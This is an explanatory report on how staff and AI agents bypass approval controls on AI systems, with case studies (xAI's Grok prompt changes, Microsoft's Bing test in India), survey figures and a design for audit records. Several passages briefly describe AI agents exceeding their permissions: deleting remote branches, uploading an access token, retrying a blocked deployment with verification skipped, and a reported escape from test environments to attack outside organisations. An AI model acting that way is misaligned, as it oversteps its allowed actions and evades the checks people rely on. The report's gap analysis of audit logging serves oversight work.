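# Detecting and deterring staff bypass of AI approval controls

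## Approval controls on AI and the ways staff get around them

An approval control is a rule, enforced by software or procedure, that an action may not take effect until an authorised person or check has approved it. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence place these controls on actions that one person or program could otherwise take alone, such as rewriting a public chatbot's instructions, running a command on a company's servers, releasing a model or adopting a new AI tool. Staff often get around these controls, usually to save time. A bypass is an action that takes effect without the required approval, or with an approval that involved no review. Approval without review counts as a bypass because it leaves the organisation about as exposed as having no approval.

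### Three approval controls

A chatbot works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. Changing one sentence of it can change the answers every user gets, with no retraining, so companies may review changes to the prompt as they review changes to software code. An employee submits the change, a colleague reads it and accepts or rejects it, and the new text goes live only if it is accepted. This review is meant to stop one person from deciding alone what the chatbot tells the public.

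A coding agent uses a language model to edit files and run commands for a developer, and asks the developer to approve its actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default requests permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. The prompts guard against an agent that misreads its task or goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes one agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are copies of the code on a shared server, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The approver is also the person waiting for the work to finish, so reading each request carefully lengthens their own wait. In the product's "auto mode", a second model, rather than the user, judges the riskier actions and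 blocks those it classes as dangerous.

Sign-off before deployment involves more people. A product team asks to release a model and a board or senior official approves, with the aim of finding dangerous behaviour before users do. Microsoft and OpenAI run a joint Deployment Safety Board for this purpose. When a model crosses capability thresholds that the two companies have defined, the board reviews it before its first release or downstream deployment, according to a Microsoft policy document that AGORA lists as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* and dates to October 2023. Some bodies that examine models only advise. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, its Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of risks and advised the company's leaders, according to the Sun Journal. Leaders bypass a control if they release a model before a required approval, but not if they overrule advice.

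Firms that use AI but don't develop it have a simpler approval process. An employee or department asks to use a tool, and the security or IT team approves it, mainly to keep confidential data from reaching outsiders. Microsoft briefly blocked its own staff from using ChatGPT in 2023, citing "security and data concerns", but later told GeekWire that it had been testing the blocking system and had turned it on for everyone by mistake.

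### Four forms of bypass

The most direct way for staff to get around an approval control is to switch it off. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting disables every permission prompt. In a code repository, an administrator can remove the review requirement, merge a change and then restore the requirement. In both cases no approval is requested, so the approval log has no entry for the action, not even a refusal or warning.

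A standing permission is a saved setting that approves a whole class of future actions in advance. It can have nearly the same effect as turning the approval check off, even though the check stays nominally on. Narrow permissions are mostly harmless. For example, a developer may reasonably let the agent run a code formatter without asking each time. A rule that allows any Python command is riskier, because an agent can write almost any action as a Python script. Anthropic reports that many users set up blanket rules like this for convenience. Its auto mode drops the ones it recognises, because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would bypass the second model. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

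Staff sometimes bypass a working approval control by doing the work outside it. An engineer might edit the live prompt on the server instead of the reviewed copy, or an employee might paste a client's contract into a personal chatbot account. The second case is unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, which means work done with AI tools or accounts the organisation has not authorised. The approval system has no record of such use.

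Staff also bypass approval controls by approving requests out of habit, without examining them. Anthropic attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after enough prompts. Users accept 93% of prompts, although some of those requests must have deserved approval. This form of bypass is hard for an auditor to detect because the log looks the same as it would if someone had reviewed each request.

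AI agents can also bypass checks. Anthropic describes an agent that, after its deployment command failed a preliminary check, retried it with an option that skips verification. Responsibility is harder to assign than when an engineer does the same thing.

### Workarounds, mistakes, fraud and permitted exceptions

The definition of bypass covers any motive. Much of this section concerns workarounds, in which staff deliberately depart from procedure to achieve the work's intended goal. A developer who skips review to repair a failing service, for example, wants what the employer wants. Someone who commits fraud also departs from procedure deliberately, but for gain at the employer's expense. A mistake involves no decision to depart from procedure, as when an engineer thinks a colleague has approved a change or confuses the live system with the test copy. All three can leave the same trace,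 a completed action with no matching approval, so the trace alone cannot justify an accusation.

An authorised exception is a bypass that the rules allow, usually in an emergency, provided that staff record it and someone reviews it afterwards. Without the record, there is only someone's word that the bypass was allowed. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but the verdict does not settle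 whether Murati's account is right. A written exemption, signed by whoever had the power to grant it, would have let her check the claim when he made it.

Using a setting that the employer permits is not a violation. If a firm lets its developers turn off permission prompts inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from everything valuable, then no approval was required there, and doing so is not a bypass even if the vendor gave the setting an alarming name. An auditor therefore needs the firm's own rule, as it stood on that date, before calling an action a breach. A control can also fail without anyone breaking a written rule, for example when a developer approves every prompt without reading it.

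### The two xAI incidents

xAI, Musk's AI company, has twice had to explain a change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok that, by its own account, went live without authorisation.

The first came to light in February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3. xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, and several users of the social network X noticed a new instruction in it: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on X. Babuschkin wrote that an employee had pushed the change because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Musk was not involved,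 according to Babuschkin, and xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should". One part of it did work, because the public could read the prompt and caught the change. But by his account they caught it after it had gone live, and he mentions no reviewer. He also didn't announce a new check on prompt edits in the posts Nolan quotes.

The second change, to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim about attacks on white farmers, to answers on unrelated subjects. One user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*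 reports that users posted the replies and CNBC reproduced them.

xAI responded the next day. An "unauthorized modification", it said, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's internal policies and core values. It said that it had investigated thoroughly and, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, had reversed the change. On its controls the company was more forthcoming than in February: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." VentureBeat printed the whole statement, which contained three promises. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on each change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up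 a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI's statement left out most of what an investigator would ask for. VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no names and no technical detail about what exactly had changed or how the change got past review. Engadget observed that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Grok generated a reply to a user blaming "some rogue employee", but that reply is not evidence of what happened inside xAI.

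Outsiders could confirm the wording of the February instruction and the symptoms in May, but they have only xAI's word for the causes of both incidents and the thoroughness of the May investigation. "Circumvented" could equally mean that an administrator switched the review off or that an engineer edited the live prompt by another route, and each would need a different fix. xAI's promise of additional checks shows that, three months after the February incident, an employee could still change what Grok told the public without anyone's approval.

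### Microsoft's test in India

An organisation can bypass a control that it helped to create, so it is not always possible to blame one employee. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described such a case to the New York Times (Roose, 2024). He said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the companies' joint safety board. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

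Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed the first release of GPT-4 technology, in early 2023. The NZ Herald's reprint of the article still carries only this denial. After publication, Microsoft reversed its position. "After more research", Shaw said, the company had found that Bing ran "a small flight", a trial release to a limited group of users, which mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

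That admission confirms the central fact. Kokotajlo's further claim that the board stood by rests on his account. It is also unclear which body was responsible at the time. Shaw spoke of a predecessor to the board, but Microsoft had written in its policy document that it and OpenAI established the joint board's processes in 2021, the year before the test. Reports of odd behaviour in India are also inconclusive. Fortune (2023) reported that users there appeared to have encountered Bing's hostile responses months before these became widely known, but Microsoft had told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 on "earlier models".

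OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by luck. An independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to Windows Central's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Journal's reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman had told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. If these accounts are right, the directors were relying on what an executive told them about approvals when they needed to see the approvals themselves.

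The Indian test would count as an authorised exception only if the rules allowed a trial without prior review and someone recorded it as an exception when it happened. Microsoft has not claimed that either condition was met, and approval after the fact does not replace them.

### From the event to a consequence

A bypass has consequences only if the organisation records it, detects it, attributes it and then responds to it.

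Recording depends on audit telemetry, which consists of records of actions, approvals and settings that systems produce automatically and the organisation keeps for others to check. The basic method of detection is reconciliation, which means matching each completed action against the approval it required and listing the actions with no valid match. Reconciliation cannot detect approval without review, because the action still has a matching approval. An organisation can check for this with a seeded test, a harmless planted request that a careful reviewer should refuse. Attribution means establishing which person, AI agent, software fault or management decision caused the bypass, and how certain that is. The response may be a penalty, but it may equally be a software repair or a change to a rule that nobody could follow.

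One weak step makes a response to a bypass much less likely, because the steps' probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time once the one before it has succeeded. A bypass then leads to a response about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If attribution succeeds only 20% of the time, the figure falls to about 10%, even if the logs are good, and staff who notice this have little reason to expect consequences.

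In May 2025 xAI could date the change almost to the minute, which suggests that some record existed, but it was the public that detected the change. Only people inside the company can know whether xAI identified the person responsible and what it did then. Microsoft's problems began at an earlier step. About two years after the test, its spokesman was still denying that the test had involved an OpenAI model, so either the records were poor or nobody had consulted them. The only response Microsoft has described is the approval that the test should have had at the start.

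## How common bypass is, and why speed rewards it

A direct count of bypasses would require a firm to carry out a full reconciliation and publish the result. The available figures come from software vendors' usage records and from surveys. Usage records accurately show what people clicked but don't include the employer's rules. Surveys can include questions about the rules, but the answers depend on the question's wording and on how much people know and will admit.

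### Usage records from a coding agent

The best usage data come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips every permission prompt. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for such commands.

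Most of these standing permissions are broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do nearly as much. If both are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone with a standing permission has one that covers nearly anything the agent might do. The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about one percentage point a week.

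These figures measure use of an option the product offers, not rule-breaking. A hobbyist working on their own laptop, for example, has no employer's rule to break. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, perhaps on a harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for most of it. The figures also don't count prompts that users approve without reviewing. Users approve 97% of prompts, slightly more than the 93% Anthropic reported earlier.

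Anthropic published the numbers to support its decision to replace manual prompts with auto mode as the default, so it had a reason to present manual approval as failing. Still, the numbers come from logs, in which a large share of users stopped the interruptions when they had a way to.

### What surveys count

In March, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a poll of 500 US business leaders, all of director rank or above, at technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. They reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running "without formal approval or oversight". This figure is the executives' estimate, and few of them can have counted the projects. It also includes projects that never needed approval, which are not bypasses.

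A later EY survey asked about bypass more directly. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported in October that 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. The figure appears to come from the AI Risk and Governance Survey that EY (2026) released on 15 September. According to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), the sample was 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. The question was whether governance had been bypassed "at some point" to meet a deployment deadline, so a single occasion counted. Neely's summary could also mean 47% of the firms piloting or deploying AI agents, which made up 91% of the sample. In that case, the share of all firms surveyed would be about 43%.

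The same survey found that 98% of the companies had a formal AI governance policy, so a missing policy can explain few of the bypasses. But 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems, so their executives may know about, and therefore report, few of the bypasses that happen there.

Zapier, which sells software for automating work, surveyed employees rather than executives. Its survey, which appears in Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*, covered 1,005 US workers in May 2026, all at companies with 500 or more employees that already paid for AI tools. Of these workers, 26% said that their organisation restricted certain AI tools and that they had used a personal device or account to reach them anyway, and 24% said they had tried other ways around AI blockers, such as a different browser. Zapier's headline figure,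 that 50% of workers have ignored their employer's restrictions, is the sum of the two answers and is right only if nobody gave both. The 26% is a share of all workers, including those whose employers restrict nothing, so the rate among workers who face a restriction is at least as high and probably higher.

Other surveys give very different figures. In a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, 31% reported unapproved tools in use, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) reports a figure more than twice as high. The larger number need not mean more bypass, because an executive at a large company can agree that "employees work around" a policy because of one incident. The word "workaround" also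 varies in meaning. In Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies*, employees worked around the AI itself, by overriding its output or redoing the work by hand, rather than skipping an approval.

Surveys of staff also miss actions that AI agents take on their own. Nearly half of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, reported at least one incident in the past year in which AI systems or agents took unapproved actions, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026).

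EY, Zapier and OneTrust all sell help with the problem their surveys describe, so their headlines deserve more distrust than their raw percentages. The surveys make it likely that many large firms have had some bypass, but they don't give the number of bypasses per hundred actions that needed approval, which is the figure an auditor would most want.

### When bypass pays

Consider an engineer who can wait for an approval or go ahead without it. From the engineer's own point of view, bypass pays when

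*G* > *pF* + *sqH*

*G* is the value to the engineer of the time saved. *p* is the probability that the bypass leads to a penalty, and *F* is the engineer's loss from the penalty. *q* is the probability that the bypass causes harm that a review would have prevented, and *H* is the total loss to everyone from that harm. The engineer bears only a share *s* of that loss.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an hour of the engineer's time is worth $100 and a penalty would cost them $1,000. The chance of a penalty is 10%, roughly the chance of any response in the earlier weak-attribution example. One bypass in a thousand causes $1 million of harm, of which the engineer bears 1%. The expected penalty is then $100 and the engineer's share of the expected harm is $10, so bypassing approval benefits them only if it saves more than $110 of their time. They will wait half an hour, which costs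 them $50, but will bypass a two-hour wait, which would cost them $200. The total expected harm from that bypass is $1,000, five times what the engineer saves.

If the engineer bore all the harm, they would wait the two hours. They don't because *s* is usually small. An employee can rarely lose much more than their job, but a bad deployment or a leak can harm customers, colleagues and shareholders. In Zapier's survey, 36% of workers had entered personal details of customers or employees into AI tools, such as identity documents and Social Security numbers. If those details leak, the people they describe suffer most. In EY's March poll, 45% of technology executives said employees' use of unauthorised AI tools had led to a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year.

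Bypass also causes harm so rarely that experience misleads engineers about the risk. If each bypass has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, an engineer who bypasses review 200 times in a year has an 82% chance of causing none that year, but is certain to save time immediately with each bypass.

*G* can include more than hours. Employees may earn a bonus for meeting a deadline or be punished for taking up AI slowly. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Even a cautious employee has a reason to bypass controls when the penalty for slowness is more certain than the penalty for bypass.

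The inequality doesn't fully predict behaviour. Many people follow rules out of conscience or habit even when breaking them would benefit them, and staff act on the value of *p* they believe, which may be far from the true one. The inequality also doesn't show that every bypass is bad. Where *G* exceeds *qH*, the loss from waiting is greater than the harm the wait prevents, and the firm would do better to drop the approval for that kind of action.

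### The compliance budget

The inequality covers one request at a time, but staff face approval requests on top of passwords, training courses and other security tasks. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that people will put in only limited effort for the organisation's benefit without getting anything back, and that each demand uses up some of that effort. Once it runs out, people comply only if doing so is easy or they expect to be caught if they don't.

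On this account, staff may comply with a request on a quiet morning but skip the same request after thirty others. A new approval control therefore takes up time and also leaves staff with less effort for existing controls. If a firm requires sign-off on trivial actions, its staff may take less care over serious ones.

Seventeen interviews can suggest an explanation but can't show how large the effect is, and the study predates today's AI tools. Anthropic's data on Claude Code offer some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may be saving their attention for decisions that seem to matter, but plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, and Anthropic thinks that most permission requests are for safe, routine actions. Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts is better evidence of fatigue,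 because people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

### How AI lengthens the wait

AI increases the gain from bypass because it produces work faster than people can review it. The simplest model in queueing theory shows why a modest increase in work can produce a large increase in delay:

average time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of requests a reviewer can handle in an hour, arrivals are the number that come in each hour, and time in system is the wait plus the review. The formula assumes a single reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that follow an exponential distribution.

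If a reviewer can handle 10 requests an hour and 8 arrive, each takes half an hour on average from arrival to decision. If 9.5 arrive, each takes two hours, all but six minutes of it waiting. A rise of less than a fifth in requests has quadrupled the delay, and at 10 an hour or more the queue grows without limit. Real queues have several reviewers and let urgent work go first, but their delays also climb steeply as they approach capacity.

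These are the two waits in the engineer's example. With the same penalty, the engineer was better off waiting at 8 requests an hour but is better off bypassing at 9.5. The example somewhat overstates the gain from bypassing, since an engineer can usually do other work while waiting, but understates it if a whole team is waiting for the approval.

Reviewers are similarly tempted to skim. A reviewer who skims, spending five minutes on each request instead of six, can handle 12 an hour instead of 10. With 9.5 requests arriving each hour, the average time per request, including the wait, falls from two hours to 24 minutes, which pleases the people waiting. Bypass also shortens the queue. If 1.5 of those 9.5 requests never reach the reviewer, the rest take half an hour on average, as before. A manager who watches only the average delay will think the control is working.

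Firms can add reviewers, but often not as fast as AI adds work. In Zapier's *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report*, 74% of practitioners describe their governance as manual. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* cites an IBM survey of 100 senior AI leaders in the UK, 77% of whom felt that risk, governance and compliance processes slowed them down. Respondents can want both speed and better control. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of those respondents also said approval, monitoring and control needed to be more effective.

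### Output and review at one firm

He and colleagues studied how code review changed at a mid-sized software company as its output grew. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

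Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The workforce also grew, so total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people who reviewed code grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

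People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 89 had a human review, and 39 of those included a comment. By the end of the period, each 100 had grown to about 310, of which roughly 211 had a human review and 65 had a comment. The number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Much of this was company policy rather than bypass, because late in the period the firm began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. An approval with no comment also doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the change, since a reviewer may read it carefully and find nothing wrong. The study is better evidence of the pressure that leads to bypass. Management openly cut back human review when reviewers could not keep up.

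The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They warn that these measures miss many defects and can't rule out a decline in quality. If the changes that went without human review were harmless, then *q* was low and the firm lost little. The firm is also unusual in having unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so others may see smaller gains in output and less strain on review.

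### Rewards for what the firm can measure

The company's target counted merged pull requests but not careful review, so an hour spent on a colleague's code added nothing to an engineer's own total. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and another that it can't. When the employer pays more for the measured task, the worker gives up more money by spending time on the other. If an engineer earns a $50 bonus for each change and a change takes an hour, an hour of careful checking costs them $50 in lost bonuses, or $100 if the bonus doubles.

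Holmström and Milgrom reached a stronger result for the case where the unmeasured task is essential and the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring. The best simple contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for output, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them.

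A firm could also measure care by counting review comments or the minutes spent on each change, but this helps only until reviewers learn what the firm counts. A reviewer can then write an empty comment or leave a page open while doing something else, so the second target has the same weakness as the first. Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on how much code ships loses no pay by taking longer.

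The software company's experience fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Output rose only about 10% at the date of the mandate, and most of the growth came later, as developers used AI more. That much code could have overwhelmed the reviewers even without a target. The developers also didn't inflate their counts by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

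Executives, who set the conditions for everyone else, are also rewarded for speed. In EY's March poll, 85% of technology executives said their organisation put speed to market first and managed risks as the technology evolved. The alternative answer was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", which few firms would claim, so the 85% probably overstates their indifference to review. IBM asked more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East what they do when AI deployment gets ahead of governance. According to IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026), 56% press ahead within agreed risk limits and about a third delay until governance is ready. Pressing ahead within agreed limits may be proper, but staff learn from it that deployment usually takes priority over governance.

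A New York Times account of OpenAI, which DT Next reprinted, describes this kind of pressure. Two employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other organisations.

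OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said that it had slowed some AI development, was strengthening security in research and testing, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He didn't dispute the emails in the reply the Times published. The Times had seen messages, but the employees were anonymous, and the newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its account doesn't establish that closer monitoring would have stopped the attacks.

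The warnings were about monitoring AI models, and nothing in the account shows that anyone skipped a required approval. The executives seem to have had the authority to make that decision. But an employee who has seen a release date take priority over a safety concern may expect to get in less trouble for skipping a review than for missing a deadline.

### Whether ignorance or poor tools explain it better

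Some staff bypass controls knowingly, though others may not know the rules. In Zapier's survey, 36% of workers were not fully confident that they knew what they could share with AI at work. But the 26% who used a personal device or account knew of the restriction, because they said in the same answer that their employer restricted the tools. Of those who used personal accounts for work, 43% said they wanted to keep their AI use private from their employer, which is hard to explain by ignorance of the rules. Help Net Security reported that one manager at a Canadian healthcare company said in the Vanson Bourne survey, "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app", and added that they understood the security implications.

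However, surveys undercount workers who bypass controls out of ignorance, because people who don't know a rule exists can't report having broken it. Those who admit to bypass are therefore mostly people who knew the rule. Zapier found that 82% of fully confident workers had received formal training, compared with 46% of those who were not very sure. Training is associated with confidence, but the published results don't compare how often the two groups got around restrictions, so we can't tell from them whether training reduces bypass.

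Poor tools are a stronger rival explanation, at least for unapproved AI use. Among people who used personal AI accounts for work, 53% preferred their own tool's interface or experience, 39% said that an employer-provided tool was too slow or difficult to get, and 33% said that their employer's tools didn't fit their needs (respondents could give several reasons). All of them worked for companies that already paid for AI tools, so for many the problem was the quality of the tools they had. In OneTrust's survey, 33% of respondents blamed the approved options for employees' use of unapproved tools. A better approved tool would reduce the gain from bypass, as a shorter wait does, but faster approval of a tool that nobody likes would not help.

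Developers who turn off the permission prompts in Claude Code keep the same model and interface and are just interrupted less, so tool quality can't explain why they do it. According to Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose to switch and may have been more productive anyway, so the figure is a poor estimate of how much the prompts reduce output, but developers might expect a gain of about that size from turning them off.

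Delay is therefore the better explanation for bypass involving coding agents and deployments that firms rushed to meet a deadline. Staff may also use unapproved AI because they dislike the approved tool, so a firm needs to find out which is the cause before it spends money on faster approvals.

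## What an audit record has to capture

An audit record should let someone who wasn't there work out who asked for an action, what exactly the action was, and who or what approved it. A log entry showing only that a command ran or that somebody clicked "yes" isn't enough.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a minimum set of evidence for AI agents' actions that have outside effects. It derives the set from 24 papers and standards but does not test it experimentally. The ten fields below largely overlap with that set but add the waiting time and the permission mode, which matter for detecting bypass.

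### One command in ten fields

Suppose a developer, Ana, asks Claude Code to tidy a shared repository. The agent proposes a command that deletes the branch `release-2.4` from the server. Her employer requires a person to approve every such deletion, and she approves this one after nine seconds.

| Field | Entry for this command | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Ana, under her own account | Who wanted the work done |
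| Acting agent | Claude Code, main session | Whether Ana typed the command or an agent issued it |
| Action and target | `git push origin --delete release-2.4` | What Ana approved, and which branch has gone |
| Rule | "A person approves every deletion on the shared server" | Whether the command needed approval at all |
| Decision | Accepted | Whether the command ran despite a refusal |
| Decided by | Ana, at the prompt | Whether a person, a standing permission or another model accepted it |
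| Waiting time | 9 seconds | Whether anyone had time to read the request |
| Permission mode | Default, with prompts on | Whether Claude Code was asking for approval at the time |
| Settings version | Code identifying that day's settings | Which rules the software was enforcing |
| Outcome | Server deleted the branch at 14:07 | Whether the command had any effect |

The exact action and target matter most, because without them the auditor knows only that Ana approved something. The record needs the values the command had when it ran. If the agent wrote the branch name as a variable, such as `$OLD`, the command text alone would not identify the branch.

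The record needs both the rule the employer wrote and the version of the settings the software enforced, because the two can differ. If the settings let every `git` command through, Ana may never have seen a prompt, and whoever chose those settings shares responsibility for the missing approval.

Koch and Wellbrock describe a purchasing agent that pauses for approval and logs that it got approval, but not who gave it or what state the firm's records were in at the time. Even if the purchase was proper, nobody can prove it. For Ana's command, the equivalent state is the branch's last commit (its latest saved version), which would show what she deleted and help a colleague restore it.

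A missing field doesn't prove a violation. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) imagines a firm that requires approval before its agent emails an attachment to an outsider. The server that logs approvals has lost an hour of records in a storage migration. Zhao classifies an email from that hour as "undecidable", because the approval may have existed, and treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault.

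### Where to collect the fields

No single system can supply all ten fields reliably.

The AI tool is the best source for the prompt, the decision, the wait between them and the permission mode, because these exist only inside it. It does not record commands that Ana types into an ordinary terminal, and its log is entirely self-reported.

A model gateway is a server that passes messages between a firm's AI tools and the company that runs the model. It can record each command the model proposes and whose credentials the tool used. It can't record an employee's click to approve a command, and it can record the command's result only if the tool sends that result back to the model. Messages that staff send from personal AI accounts don't pass through the gateway.

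The code repository's server can record the deletion, with the time and the account. If the agent used Ana's credentials, the entry looks the same as if she had typed the command. The repository can also record reviews of proposed changes and any change to the review requirement, which matters when an administrator switches the requirement off for a few minutes.

A cloud platform can record changes to live systems, such as an edit to a chatbot's prompt on the server, but not what happened on a developer's laptop beforehand. The identity system records sign-ins and group membership, so an auditor can tell whether an approver had the authority to approve a change on the date they did so. It doesn't record what people did after signing in.

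Auditors learn more from these sources by combining them. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi explains how the security team at Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, matches Claude Code's records by time and machine with those of security software on the same laptop. Claude Code's records show the command and the request behind it, and the security software's records show the programs, files and network connections that followed. The team also recommends Anthropic's Compliance API for records of Claude use on the web and of administrative events such as permission changes.

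Systems with several agents need more collection points. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating such systems, also records messages between agents, delegation between agents, and writes to an agent's memory.

### What Claude Code records

Claude Code can send its records to a central collector through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. Export is off until someone configures it. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, each permission decision then produces an event containing the tool's name, the decision (accept or reject), the source of the decision, and an identifier that links the event to a later one with the outcome.

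The source field shows whether the developer answered "yes" once, chose "don't ask again", refused, or dismissed the prompt. Its broadest value, "config", normally means that Claude Code decided without asking anyone, which may be because of company policy, the developer's own standing permission, a mode that skips prompts, or a verdict from the second model in auto mode. Since version 2.1.301, the event has also included the permission mode and the second model's verdict, so an auditor can identify the last two cases. The record therefore shows when an action was taken with prompts switched off, which a plain list of approvals would not.

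Company policy and personal standing permissions remain hard to tell apart. When Ana chooses "don't ask again" in an interactive session, Claude Code labels that decision as her permanent choice, but it labels later matching commands "config", the same label it uses for company policy. Standing permissions are common, so this ambiguity could affect many records. The event also has no field for the rule or setting that refused a command. Some versions up to 2.1.311 could send a separate safety event that gave the source of the rule, but Anthropic removed that event in 2.1.312.

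The decision event also doesn't record how long a command waited for a permission decision, and a short wait can be a sign of careless review. Tracing, a separate feature, records each timed stage of a task as a span, and one of these spans measures the wait. Tracing is in beta and off by default, so a firm that exports only events has no direct measure of the wait. The span can also cover an automatic check in auto mode, so an auditor has to read it together with the decision's source.

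By default, Claude Code doesn't send the collector the text of prompts and replies or the arguments of commands. The collector would record that Ana accepted a shell command and that it succeeded, but not which command or which branch. To capture those details, the most important field in the table, an administrator has to turn on detailed tool logging.

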